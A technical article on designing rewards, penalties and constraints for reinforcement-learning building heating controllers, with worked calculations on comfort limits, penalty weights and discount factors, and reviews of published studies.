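# Penalties and hard constraints for keeping learned building controllers within comfort limits

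## The building, the controller and the comfort limit

A building controller decides every few minutes how hard the heating or cooling should run. In most buildings the controller is a thermostat or a list of written rules. Since about 2017 researchers have also trained controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error against a numerical score. They want to save energy. Buildings account for about 30% of the world's energy use, as Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues report in *Sinergym* (2024), and in developed countries heating, ventilation and air conditioning account for more than half of a building's energy demand.

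A controller scored only on energy use may learn never to turn the heating on, so the designer must also account for comfort. The designer can penalize discomfort in the score, set a limit on discomfort that training must meet, or block certain actions regardless of what the controller proposes. This section introduces the terms needed to distinguish these methods and a building simple enough for example calculations.

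### A thermostat in the terms of reinforcement learning

A simple example is a room where a thermostat switches a heat pump on below 20 °C and off above 21 °C. The room, the heat pump and the weather form the environment. Its state is everything that affects what happens next, including the air temperature, the heat stored in the walls and floor, the weather and the time of day. The action is the heat pump's setting. The policy is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. This thermostat's policy is a single line written by hand.

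*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers for a simulated house in Brussels. Every 15 minutes, the learned policy received 27 numbers covering the distance to the upper and lower comfort limits, the time of day and week, the previous action, and forecasts of weather and comfort limits up to 12 hours ahead. It returned one number, the speed of the heat pump's compressor. The inputs described only part of the state. For instance, they did not include the temperature of the walls, which matters a good deal in a heavy building.

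The reward is a single number per step. Here it could be the negative of the electricity used in the last 15 minutes, minus a penalty for cold. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Designers can't expect training to produce a result they care about if that result doesn't affect the total.

Rewards far in the future usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. Liebeskind and colleagues searched over values from 0.97 to 0.999, a range in which small differences have large effects. With 15-minute steps, a cold room 24 hours from now counts about 5% as much as a cold room now at γ = 0.97, 38% at 0.99 and 91% at 0.999. The planning horizon is the stretch of future that a controller takes into account. It fades out gradually for a learned controller, while other controllers have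 a sharp cut-off. A common rule of thumb puts the learned controller's horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 25 hours for γ = 0.99. The horizon's length matters in a building because electricity costs begin immediately, while a room can take hours to get cold.

Four methods come up again and again in this field:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) tries out the current policy, improves it, and limits how far any one update can move it.
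- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network, the critic, to predict the total reward that follows an action, and a second, the actor, to pick the action with the highest prediction.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also has an actor and critics, but the actor draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, and training pays a bonus for keeping some randomness.
- MPC (model predictive control) needs no trial and error: at each step it uses a model of the building to compute the best plan over a fixed horizon, applies the first action, and plans again.

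The MPC that Liebeskind and colleagues tested looked exactly 24 hours ahead, which is 96 steps.

Learning by trial and error takes too long in a real building. Each learned controller in that study trained on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, about 34 years of operation. Researchers therefore train controllers in simulators, three of which are relevant here. BOPTEST is a collection of ready-made simulated buildings with a common interface and a fixed set of performance measures, so different teams can test controllers on the same building. Sinergym, from the University of Granada, connects reinforcement learning software to EnergyPlus, an established building simulator, and comes with 87 ready-made combinations of building, weather and task. Google's sbsim is an open-source simulator of office buildings, which its developers calibrate against sensor records from real offices.

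### Measuring comfort

The simplest way to describe comfort is with a comfort band, a range of acceptable indoor temperatures. The band is often narrower when people are present. For the BOPTEST heat-pump house, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) gives a band of 21 to 24 °C in occupied hours and 15 to 30 °C otherwise. The family is home before 07:00 and from 20:00 on weekdays, and all weekend.

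A band alone does not measure how badly a controller misses it. The usual unit for that is the kelvin-hour (K h), one degree outside the band for one hour. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, write the discomfort of one step as

discomfort = max(0, lower limit − T, T − upper limit) × step length in hours

where T is the room temperature. Adding up the steps gives the total. BOPTEST's official measure, set out in IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* (IBPSA is the association of building simulation researchers behind the project), is the same quantity averaged over all zones of the building. The averaging can hide things. If one zone out of five sits 5 K too cold for ten hours and the other four are fine, the building's score is 10 K h per zone, and nobody in the building experienced that.

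The occupancy schedule strongly affects total discomfort, because a building that warms slowly must start heating before the tighter band applies. The built-in controller of the BOPTEST house gets no forecast of the band. In tests by Liebeskind and colleagues, it accumulated an average of 59.1 K h of discomfort over two weeks, including 29.3 K h in the two hours after a switch in the schedule.

Another common measure is the share of time outside the band. Level(s), the European Union's common framework of building indicators, includes a measure of this kind called time outside of thermal comfort range (Dodd, Donatello and Cordella, 2020, *Level(s) indicator 4.2*). It is easy to explain to a tenant, but it doesn't measure how far the temperature is outside the band. With a lower limit of 20 °C, a room that stays at 19.9 °C all day is outside the band 100% of the time and accumulates 2.4 K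 h. A room that drops to 12 °C for three hours is outside for an eighth of the day and accumulates 24 K h. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing learned controllers for a data centre, and concluded that the share of time was not a consistently reliable way to judge them.

Kelvin-hours have a milder version of the same weakness. As Shi and Jones point out, violations of quite different size and length can produce the same average, so the worst temperature reached is also worth reporting. Energy figures mean little without discomfort figures beside them. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) reports one exploratory run on a BOPTEST office in which the researchers refitted two constants in their controllers. Energy use fell to between 0.68 and 0.99 of its earlier level in the heating tests, but discomfort rose to between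 1.5 and 3.8 times its earlier level.

### What ASHRAE Standard 55 requires

Engineers looking for an authoritative comfort limit usually turn to Standard 55 of ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. The 2023 edition mandates no operating set points, because clothing and activity vary from person to person (ASHRAE, 2023). Papers on building control still sometimes attribute fixed seasonal temperatures to the standard.

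A controller can score zero kelvin-hours and still fail the ASHRAE standard, which limits predicted mean vote (PMV) and also has requirements for local discomfort and temperature swings. PMV is the predicted average vote of a group of people on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A formula calculates it from the heat balance of a human body, using air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, activity and clothing. ASHRAE (2022), an addendum from the end of 2022 whose changes reappear in the 2023 edition, requires a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5. In field studies, roughly 80% of occupants were satisfied within those limits. The requirements for temperature swings include a limit of 1.1 °C from peak to trough on cycles of 15 minutes or less that occupants can't control.

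Spaces where people control the temperature by opening and closing windows can use a second, adaptive method, which bases the acceptable indoor temperature range on the weather outside.

The 2023 edition is still current. Two addenda dated 31 August 2026 do not change the comfort limits. One changes the number of occupants who must answer a comfort survey (ASHRAE, 2026), and the other adds an optional survey question about how sensitive people are to heat and cold (ASHRAE, 2026).

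PMV is hard for a controller to use because it depends heavily on clothing, which most buildings have no sensor for. An extra 0.1 clo (a business suit is about 1 clo) lowers the comfortable range by about 0.8 °C. Shi and Jones chose kelvin-hours partly because PMV requires additional assumptions about factors such as clothing. The standard's scope also suits homes poorly. ASHRAE notes in *Thermal Comfort*, its guide for owners and occupants, that Standard 55 does not cover people who are asleep. The BOPTEST family's tight band applies on weekdays from evening to early morning, and the family is presumably asleep for much of that time.

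A temperature band is therefore a stand-in for comfort, and the designer has to choose and defend it. According to the guide, building codes in the United States require 68 °F (20 °C), but this figure is neither a requirement of Standard 55 nor a proxy for comfort. The example below uses 20 °C as a plausible lower limit.

### One room in numbers

Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest model of a room that is still useful for control:

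C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q_heating + Q_people + Q_sun

The left side is the heat storage C, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, times the rate at which the temperature changes. The right side contains the heat flows, which are exchange with the outdoors through walls of thermal resistance R and gains from the heating, people, appliances and the sun. The worked example leaves out people and sun, and writes 1/R as a heat loss in watts per degree.

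| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat loss | 150 W/K |
| Heat storage | 6 kWh/K |
| Most heat the heat pump can give | 6 kW |
| Heat per unit of electricity | 3 |
| Lower comfort limit | 20 °C |
| Outdoor temperature | 0 °C |

To hold 20 °C, the heat pump must replace the heat the room loses, which is 150 W/K × 20 K = 3 kW. At three units of heat per unit of electricity, this takes 1 kW of electricity, or 24 kWh a day. The heat pump then runs at half its capacity. At full power it could hold 20 °C until the outdoor temperature fell to −20 °C, and no controller could meet the limit in colder weather.

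When the heating is turned off, the room still loses 3 kW at first. The heat comes from what the room has stored, so the temperature starts falling at 3 kW ÷ 6 kWh/K = 0.5 K per hour. The fall slows as the room gets closer to the outdoor temperature. Solving the equation gives T = 20 × e^(−t/40), with t in hours.

| Hours with heating off | Room temperature | Discomfort so far | Electricity not used so far |
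|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 °C | 0.25 K h | 1 kWh |
| 8 | 16.4 °C | 15 K h | 8 kWh |
| 24 | 11.0 °C | 119 K h | 24 kWh |
| 48 | 6.0 °C | 401 K h | 48 kWh |

Discomfort grows slowly at first and then quickly, while the electricity saved rises steadily from the first minute. If the room has to be warm again later, most of that electricity use is only postponed. After eight hours off, the heat pump needs 6.7 hours at full power to return the room to 20 °C, which uses 13.3 kWh. Holding 20 °C for the whole 14.7 hours would have used 14.7 kWh. The net saving is therefore about 1.3 kWh, not the 8 kWh saved while the heat pump was off, and it comes with 26.7 K h of discomfort.

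Each kelvin-hour below 20 °C saves 0.15 kWh of heat loss, or 0.05 kWh of electricity, once the room has returned to its starting temperature. These figures are useful for setting the penalty for discomfort.

Real buildings are more complicated. A heat pump delivers less heat per unit of electricity when it is cold outside, and floor heating has to warm the slab before it warms the room. The MPC that Liebeskind and colleagues used for the Brussels house tracks five temperatures instead of one. These complications change the numbers, but reducing the heating still brings immediate savings and a delayed drop in room temperature.

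### Three ways to impose the limit

With the room in hand, the three methods are easy to state. A penalty is a charge for discomfort inside the reward:

reward = −electricity − w × discomfort

The penalty weight w is the number of kWh of electricity that counts the same as one kelvin-hour of comfort violation. The penalty allows the room to get cold, but training favors this only when the electricity saved outweighs the penalty.

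An average constraint limits discomfort directly instead of including it in the reward. Training searches for the policy that uses the least electricity among those whose expected total discomfort is at most some limit, say 2 K h per day. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy that causes no discomfort on nine days and 20 K h on the tenth still meets it exactly.

An action restriction is a rule outside the reward that blocks or changes actions while the controller runs. In the example, it could force the heat pump to full power whenever the room reads below 20.2 °C. At 0 °C outdoors, the room loses about 0.13 K in a 15-minute step with the heating off, so this rule would hold the 20 °C limit whatever the policy proposed, provided that the room starts warm and the sensor works. Colder weather requires a wider margin, because below about −12 °C outdoors an unheated room at 20.2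 °C loses more than 0.2 K in a single step and falls below the limit before the rule can act. Penalties and average constraints shape the policy during training but do not correct its bad choices once it is installed.

Researchers use "hard constraint" for both average constraints and action restrictions. Liebeskind and colleagues define a hard formulation as zero violation at every step, but they apply the label to learners that, as they acknowledge, constrain only an expected discounted sum. They also cite a 2023 paper by Ceusters and colleagues whose title uses "hard constraints" for a safety layer, which corrects actions before they reach the equipment. A buyer who takes "hard" to mean that the room cannot get cold would be right about only some of these systems, so it is worth asking whether anything can overrule the policy once the building is running. In the Liebeskind study nothing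 could, and every controller labelled hard left the comfort band at times.

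## Checking what the controller does when cost outweighs comfort

A designer can find one serious fault in a reward before training by comparing two controllers that need no learning. The first is the minimum-action policy, which always chooses the lowest setting available, usually off in a heated room. The second is any controller that keeps the room comfortable enough for its occupants, and the existing thermostat will usually do. The designer runs both through the same simulated cold spell and adds up the reward each would earn. If the minimum-action policy earns more, successful training will produce a cold building.

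### Scoring two fixed controllers

With 0 °C outdoors and the heating off, the room from the previous section eventually settles at 0 °C, 20 K below the limit. Every hour then adds 20 K h of discomfort, which gives a penalty of 0.8 kWh at a weight of 0.04 kWh per kelvin-hour. Holding 20 °C takes 1 kWh of electricity an hour and causes no discomfort. Leaving the heating off therefore gives the lower total, and no temperature in between does better. Holding 10 °C, for instance, takes 0.5 kWh of electricity and adds a penalty of 0.4 kWh, for a total of 0.9 kWh.

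"Off" is therefore the optimum of this reward, and a larger network or a longer training run would only make the controller reach it more reliably. This failure is reward misspecification, because the policy that scores best is one the designer would reject. A learned controller maximises the reward exactly as written, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues put it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a broader family of such faults under the name reward hacking, and calls a reward hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. The fault in the room's reward is a penalty for cold that is too low, not a loophole. Heating scores better than "off" only when that penalty is above 0.05.

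The test is easy to get wrong in a heavy building, because the minimum-action policy can draw on the heat stored in a warm room without using energy. Suppose the designer raises the weight to 0.06. In the long run, "off" now incurs a penalty of 1.2 an hour, against 1.0 for holding 20 °C, so the reward passes. But in a simulation that starts at 20 °C, "off" accumulates only 119 K h of discomfort on the first day, a penalty of 7.1, while the thermostat uses 24 kWh, a penalty of 24. The running total for "off" stays lower for about ten days, so a designer who tested only a single winter day would wrongly reject the reward. To compare long-run penalties, the designer can let each room's temperature settle before scoring begins, or add the energy needed to reheat the cold room at the end.

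The same mistake can enter training if the software assumes the building stops operating when an episode ends. Heat left in the walls then adds nothing to the total reward, so the best policy stops heating some time before the end. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling valves whose training treats time limits as interruptions, so rewards after the cut-off still count.

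Some training set-ups already do half of this test. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts every episode by simulating an ordinary feedback controller with a fixed set point, and measures the learner's reward relative to that run. Adding a minimum-action run would complete the test.

### A sound reward and a controller that still stays off

Even if a reward passes the test, training can still produce a controller that leaves the heating off. Suppose the designer sets a flat penalty of 1.5 for every hour outside the comfort band, regardless of how far outside. The table compares this penalty with two linear ones. Each row is a constant heating power, and the costs are long-run hourly averages.

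| Share of the power that holds 20 °C | Room settles at | Linear, 0.04 per K h | Flat, 1.5 per hour | Linear, 0.06 per K h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (off) | 0 °C | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 5 °C | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 10 °C | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 15 °C | 0.95 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 20 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the flat charge, holding 20 °C has by far the lowest total cost, but small changes to a policy that keeps the heating off don't reveal this. A little heat adds to the electricity bill while the room stays outside the comfort band, so the charge doesn't fall and the total cost rises with each small step. "Off" is therefore a local optimum, with a lower cost than any similar policy but a higher cost than holding 20 °C. The linear charge of 0.06 has the same best policy, but every step from "off" towards it lowers the total cost.

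Whether training gets stuck near "off" depends on where it starts. A policy that tries settings evenly across the whole range averages half of full power, which happens to hold this room at 20 °C, so it would reach the low-cost region early. A policy that has already drifted close to "off" would not. From 0 °C, the room needs almost 28 hours at full power to reach the band, or 111 consecutive 15-minute steps, and small random variations around "off" will practically never produce that. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general point that when learners change their policy gradually and sample only nearby alternatives, where they end up depends on the starting point and on how far away they sample.

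The table leaves out that a real policy can respond to the temperature. Just inside the band, a little heat keeps the room comfortable slightly longer. A run that starts with a warm room therefore contains some useful experience, but only from the short time before the room drops out of the band.

Two features of the algorithms can make the trap harder to leave. First, some policies choose among a few settings with a softmax, a formula that turns the settings' scores into probabilities. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a paper on learners that may decline to act, uses an exact identity for these policies: the training signal on a setting's score is that setting's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. If the policy chooses "heat" once in a thousand steps, a reward advantage of 1 gives a signal of about 0.001. Second, controllers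 with a continuous setting may have their output clipped at the edge of the range. The networks that Liebeskind and colleagues trained could output a number below the lowest compressor speed, and the software then clipped that number to the lowest speed. Below this limit, changing the output doesn't change the action, so the critic gives no signal. Liebeskind and colleagues added a training term that keeps the output near the usable range.

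In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) chose a linear penalty for eight simulated houses in Morocco because it gives a continuous signal to learn from, as the table illustrates. The experimental evidence for this advantage is weaker than the arithmetic. In *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (2023), a learner with a graded reward needed 5 rounds of training to reach a level that took 20 rounds with a yes-or-no comfort penalty, so the yes-or-no penalty slowed training but did not stop it.

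A penalty that grows with discomfort can also stop growing once the discomfort is large enough. In the hotel reward of Ali and colleagues, the comfort penalty increases until the temperature is 2 °C off, then stays at its maximum. In one series of simulated runs, the controller spent between 11 and 51% of its steps beyond that point, where a slightly better temperature did not reduce the penalty.

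### When the benefit of heating comes too late

Suppose the lower limit in the example room is 17 °C at night and 20 °C from 07:00. At full power the room would eventually settle at 40 °C, so the time it needs to warm from 17 to 20 °C is

40 h × ln((40 − 17) / (40 − 20)) ≈ 5.6 h

The heat pump has to start at about 01:25 for the room to reach the limit by 07:00. Until then, the controller is charged for 2 kWh of electricity an hour and avoids no discomfort. If it waits until 07:00 to start heating, the room accumulates 8.2 K h of discomfort before it reaches the limit.

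At 5-minute steps, 5.6 hours is 67 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 67 steps ahead keeps 0.99^67 ≈ 51% of its value. With 0.891, which appears again below, it keeps about 0.04%, so the cold morning has practically no influence on what the controller does at 01:25. Published settings fall in between. Ali and colleagues use 0.98 at 5-minute steps, which leaves 26%.

The discount factor can determine whether heating is worthwhile. One kWh of electricity becomes 3 kWh of heat and warms the room by 0.5 K. This extra warmth fades with a time constant of 40 hours, so if the room stays below the comfort limit, it avoids a total of 20 K h of discomfort. At a penalty of 0.06 kWh per K h, that is equivalent to 1.2 kWh, more than the 1 kWh used. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 5-minute step, only 3.4 of the 20 K h count, equivalent to 0.2 kWh. With a factor of 0.891, only 0.35 K h count,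 equivalent to 0.02 kWh. In both cases the best policy is to leave the heating off, even though the same penalty favors heating when future discomfort is not discounted.

An overly short horizon is therefore a kind of misspecification, and more training doesn't fix it. The designer can detect it by scoring the two fixed controllers again, this time from the same warm room and with the discount that training will use. In the example, with a weight of 0.06 and a discount of 0.99, "off" has a discounted cost of 1.7 and holding 20 °C has a discounted cost of 8.3. If heating has the lower long-run cost but the higher discounted cost, the horizon is too short and the weight may be fine.

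Model predictive control (MPC) has the same weakness, but more severely. A plan that ends after 24 hours includes only 9 of the 20 K h. Engineers can account for the rest by adding a terminal cost, which depends on the building's state at the end of the plan. The MPC of Liebeskind and colleagues had no terminal cost, and it began to heat only at higher penalty weights than their learned controllers did.

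A long horizon helps little if the controller can't estimate how much heat the building holds. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) notes that existing controllers often handle this by taking a history of observations as input or by using networks with memory.

### A building where the lowest setting was right

The minimum-action policy is not always a bad controller. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, ran it on the sbsim model of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, for 6 July 2023, a mild day with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. The controller set the temperatures of the supply air (12 to 27 °C) and the hot water (37 to 82 °C). Fans and pumps ran all day regardless of these settings.

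*Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training* (Goldfeder and Sipple, 2024) introduced the simulator and the reward. The reward combines comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and Li and Zhang kept the default weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Li and Zhang compared the building's written schedule with several versions of SAC and with the lowest settings held all day.

| Controller | Replay buffer at the start | Cost per day |
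|---|---|---|
| Written schedule | none | $41.27 |
| SAC, default set-up | filled from the schedule | $37.18 |
| SAC | empty | $35.57 |
| SAC, water allowed down to 27 °C | empty | $35.51 |
| Minimum action | none | $35.51 |
| Minimum action, water at 27 °C | none | $35.48 |

None of these controllers broke the comfort limits. Sunshine and heat already in the building kept the occupied zones within those limits even at the lowest settings. Li and Zhang call the $35.51 cost the energy floor. Electricity accounts for $35.44 and gas for 7 cents, so cooler water saved only another 3 cents.

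The default SAC cut the schedule's cost by 9.9% with no discomfort, but a constant setting would have saved more, which only the minimum-action run shows. Li and Zhang traced most of the remaining $1.67 gap to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which SAC learns. The standard set-up fills the buffer with five days (1,440 steps) of data from the written schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C in occupied hours. Starting with an empty buffer removed $1.61 of the gap, or 96%.

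They think the early data led the critic to overrate hot water. SAC's bonus for randomness also works against a policy that always picks a value at the edge of the range. The experiment is better evidence that the buffer matters than that this explanation is right in detail. They report one cost for each set-up, with no spread over repeated runs, but the improvement is much larger than the differences among the eight set-ups with a filled buffer. Those eight varied in reward weights, planning horizon and inputs, and cost between $37.18 and $37.42. The reward favored the minimum here, but training stopped short of it, which is the reverse of a controller stuck at "off".

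Li and Zhang also found that the discount was 0.891, because the simulator attaches a discount of 0.9 to every step and the learning software multiplies it by its own 0.99. This unintentionally shortens the planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. Correcting the error changed little on this day, when there was nothing to preheat for, and the cost was $37.41. When they also doubled the comfort weight to 0.4, the controller preheated heavily and the cost rose to $38.49, since a longer horizon strengthens whatever the reward already favors.

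They limit these findings to mild conditions and expect active heating to become necessary once the outdoor air is more than 15 to 20 K below the set point. The default reward is worth testing again in such weather. Its comfort term can subtract at most 0.2 per step, while energy and carbon together can subtract up to 0.8. If keeping people warm added more than a quarter of the maximum energy and carbon to the minimum, heating would reduce the reward more than even the worst possible comfort score.

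Researchers can't tell whether a controller has learned to heat from a day on which the minimum-action policy keeps everyone comfortable. Liebeskind and colleagues left out the summer, days 173 to 266 of the year, for their heating-only house. Li and Zhang recommend that researchers report minimum-action results, check the quality of any data loaded into the buffer, and look for doubled discounts.

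### Published controllers that gave up on comfort

Clear cases of misspecification are easy to find. With low penalty weights, every controller that Liebeskind and colleagues tested left the heating off and accumulated 2,390 K h of discomfort. These included the MPC, which has no training run that could get stuck, so failed training cannot explain its behavior.

Ali and colleagues describe the equivalent fault for cooling. Their reward compares energy use with a target, but gives no bonus for staying below it, because the controller would then earn reward for keeping the valve closed "while comfort collapses". Their controller has so far only made recommendations to a real hotel without operating the valves, so the lesson comes from design and simulation.

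Both kinds of failure appear in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026), which uses a public competition on simulated commercial buildings. The paper's MPC planned one step ahead and found its best action by searching systematically through the options. Lowering its comfort weight far enough cut the energy and carbon part of its score from 8.3 to 4.6 thousandths per step and raised the comfort part from 0.2 to 137.5, a failure caused by the weight rather than the optimiser.

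They also trained PPO with the competition's own fixed weights, which value comfort at about four times what it costs to provide. It still didn't learn to keep people comfortable. The comfort loss fell from 21.9 thousandths per step at the first evaluation to 5.7 after 400,000 steps, but was back at 21.2 by 3 million steps. This training run missed a better policy that was available, since another PPO learner with the same network but a penalty weight that changed during training reached a total loss of 28.0 thousandths under the competition's score, compared with 47.1 for the fixed weights.

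That makes it a training failure, though the policy may not have been stuck in a local optimum, because it improved and then got worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward shared by all zones hides the effect of any one cold zone, but they did not test this.

*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) is harder to classify. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey trained SAC and PPO on the BOPTEST heat-pump house with the same reward, which subtracts €1 per kelvin-hour of discomfort, the cost of electricity, and about 1.3 cents per compressor start. SAC never switched the heat pump off. PPO kept it off for 61% of the steps in a cold fortnight and 82% in a typical one, and they write that PPO leaves the zone cold. But in their results, PPO caused slightly less discomfort than the built-in controller in both periods and had a lower running cost, so the zone was cold only in comparison with SAC's.

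The paper doesn't report each controller's total reward, and estimating it depends on the units in the results table. The table lists the built-in controller's energy use over the cold fortnight as 3.5 kWh. For a whole house of 192 m², that would average only 10 W, so the energy and cost figures must be per square metre. The reward as written uses the full electricity cost, so the cost figures have to be multiplied by the floor area. Electricity and discomfort then add up to about €195 for SAC and €129 for PPO in the cold fortnight, and about €127 and €59 in the typical one. On this reading, PPO was the better optimiser, and the heat pump stayed off so much because €1 per kelvin-hour was a low penalty for discomfort in that house. Any shortfall in training would then be SAC's, even though most occupants would prefer that controller. The calculation is rough because both controllers were trained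 on a simplified model of the house with a discount factor of 0.99.

None of these building studies demonstrates a controller trapped at "off" by a local optimum. A convincing example of such a trap comes from a game in which an agent must cross an invisible path. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) added a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that walks correctly avoids it. Yet every network tested ended with a success rate of zero, with the agent moving around places it had already visited safely until time ran out. Bonuses for visiting new situations restored two of the networks to success rates of 0.55 to 0.60. The same penalty caused no collapse in a second game, which had no place to wait without being penalized. An unheated room under a flat penalty differs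 from the first game because waiting there is heavily penalized, but in both cases small departures from waiting earn no reward.

### Telling a bad reward from a bad training run

When a trained controller leaves the heating off, the most direct check is to compare its total reward with that of the acceptable controller, over the same episodes and with the discount used in training. If the trained controller scores higher, the fault is in the reward or the discount. If it scores lower, training has failed to find a better policy that is known to exist. For this check, the designer needs to record energy and discomfort separately from the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also advises. The textbook adds that a policy stuck at one end of its range can point to a software error, so it is worth checking that the equipment receives the action the policy chose.

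The designer can get further evidence by restarting from a policy that heats, first training the network to imitate the thermostat and then continuing with the proposed reward. With the linear penalty of 0.04, the policy should drift back to "off", and its reward should rise as it does. With the flat penalty of 1.5, it should stay near 20 °C, because even a slightly lower temperature triggers the full penalty. Li and Zhang's result suggests that data from an existing controller can keep a learner close to that controller's behavior even when the reward favors something else, so the total reward is more reliable evidence than whether the heating stays on.

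Repeating the training with other random seeds, more exploration or a different algorithm also helps distinguish a misspecified reward from a local optimum. A misspecified reward should push competent learners towards similar behavior, while a local optimum traps only some runs. The randomness of a policy's actions and the critic's prediction error are common indicators, but both can mislead. In the path game, the trapped policies still acted very randomly, but only within the safe area, and the critic's prediction error had fallen almost to zero.

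For a building with a good model, the designer can compute the best possible result and compare the learned controller with it. *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022) did this for one temperature-controlled zone. In the example shown, the learned controller used 10.29 kWh with 13.2 K h of discomfort, and the computed optimum used 10.66 kWh with 12.4 K h. The optimum was computed with the measurement noise known in advance. Because the gap is so small, further training could improve the controller only slightly, and a designer who finds 13 K h too high would have to change the reward.

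A higher weight corrects the linear penalty of 0.04, but a larger flat charge doesn't correct the other fault. If the flat charge is raised tenfold, to 15 per hour, "off" costs 15 and half the holding power costs 15.5, so the first step towards heating still increases the cost.

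## Writing comfort as a penalty and setting its weight

A designer who puts comfort into the reward has to decide what to measure, how the penalty grows with discomfort, how to put it on the same scale as energy, and how much weight to give it. In the example room, a linear penalty favors heating only at weights above 0.05 kWh per kelvin-hour. Real designs need a much higher weight because a room often has to be warm by a set time, heat pumps become less efficient in cold weather, and learned controllers discount the future.

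### What to measure

Sinergym's default reward penalizes only the distance outside the comfort band. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 6,000 simulated buildings, instead penalizes the squared distance from a target such as 21 °C. With that target, a room at 22 °C is penalized as much as one at 20 °C, so the controller gains little by storing heat before an hour when energy is expensive. A band lets the controller store heat without penalty while the room stays inside it, but a controller that saves energy will settle at the band's edge, because the penalty is no higher there than in the middle.

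In a building with several rooms, the designer must also combine the rooms' discomfort into one number. Suppose the reward subtracts the total electricity of five rooms like the one in the example, but only their average discomfort. Each room's discomfort then counts for a fifth as much, so the weight has to exceed 0.25 instead of 0.05. Changing the time step can cause a similar error. If the software subtracts the same amount per degree at every step, whatever the step's length, moving from hourly to 15-minute steps effectively quadruples the weight.

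Other terms in the reward also shift the balance between energy and comfort. The reward in *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* penalized the controller each time it switched a zone's comfort control on or off. When the researchers raised that penalty, the controller tended to leave units off, which saved energy but made the temperature less comfortable.

### The threshold for a linear penalty

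Suppose the room stays at a constant temperature T, at or below the 20 °C limit. Each hour it uses 0.15 × (T − T_out) / 3 kWh of electricity and incurs a penalty of w × (20 − T). Lowering T by one degree saves 0.15 / 3 kWh an hour and adds w to the penalty. The two are equal at

threshold weight = heat loss per degree / heat-pump efficiency = 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 kWh per K h

Below a weight of 0.05, each degree colder improves the total, so the best steady policy is no heating. Above it, each degree colder makes the total worse, so the best policy holds 20 °C. No weight makes 18 °C uniquely best, and at exactly 0.05 all temperatures up to 20 °C score the same. The outdoor temperature does not change this threshold, because colder weather adds the same amount to the cost of holding 20 °C as it does for 19 °C.

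The threshold also applies when the temperature varies, since each kelvin-hour of shortfall still saves 0.05 kWh once the room is back at its starting temperature. With any higher weight, the penalty for the eight-hour shutdown in the first section exceeds its energy saving.

Discounting raises the threshold. For this room the formula becomes

threshold weight = (heat loss + discount rate × heat storage) / efficiency

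where the discount rate per hour is −ln γ divided by the step length. With 15-minute steps, the threshold is 0.058 for γ = 0.999, 0.13 for 0.99 and 0.29 for 0.97. A designer who changes the discount factor while tuning the learning algorithm therefore changes how much the reward values comfort.

### Quadratic, exponential and mixed penalties

A flat penalty for every hour outside the band can trap training at "off", as the previous section showed, so most designers let the penalty grow with the shortfall. A quadratic penalty is w × s² per hour, where s is the number of degrees below the limit. Letting the room cool slightly further saves 0.05 kWh per degree and adds 2ws to the penalty. The best policy balances the two at

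s = 0.05 / (2w) = 0.025 / w

With a weight of 0.05, the room stays 0.5 K too cold, which adds up to 12 K h of discomfort a day. Doubling the weight halves the shortfall, but no finite weight removes it, because a quadratic penalty is almost zero for very small violations. The simplest fix is to set the limit in the reward half a degree above the real one.

Campoy-Nieves and colleagues also offer an exponential penalty in Sinergym. One such formula is w × (e^s − 1). Near the limit it behaves like a linear penalty, so it holds 20 °C at any weight above 0.05. At a weight of 0.01, the room settles 1.6 K below the limit instead of going unheated. However, the penalty can become very large. For a room 10 K too cold, it is about 22,000 times the weight, and an untrained controller may well let a room get that cold. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC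 control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) preferred Sinergym's linear reward for their tests because the exponential one favors comfort over energy.

Engineers who design model predictive control (MPC) often penalize constraint violations with the sum of a linear and a quadratic term, as in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013). A large enough linear term keeps the controller within the limit whenever possible, and the quadratic term penalizes large violations disproportionately.

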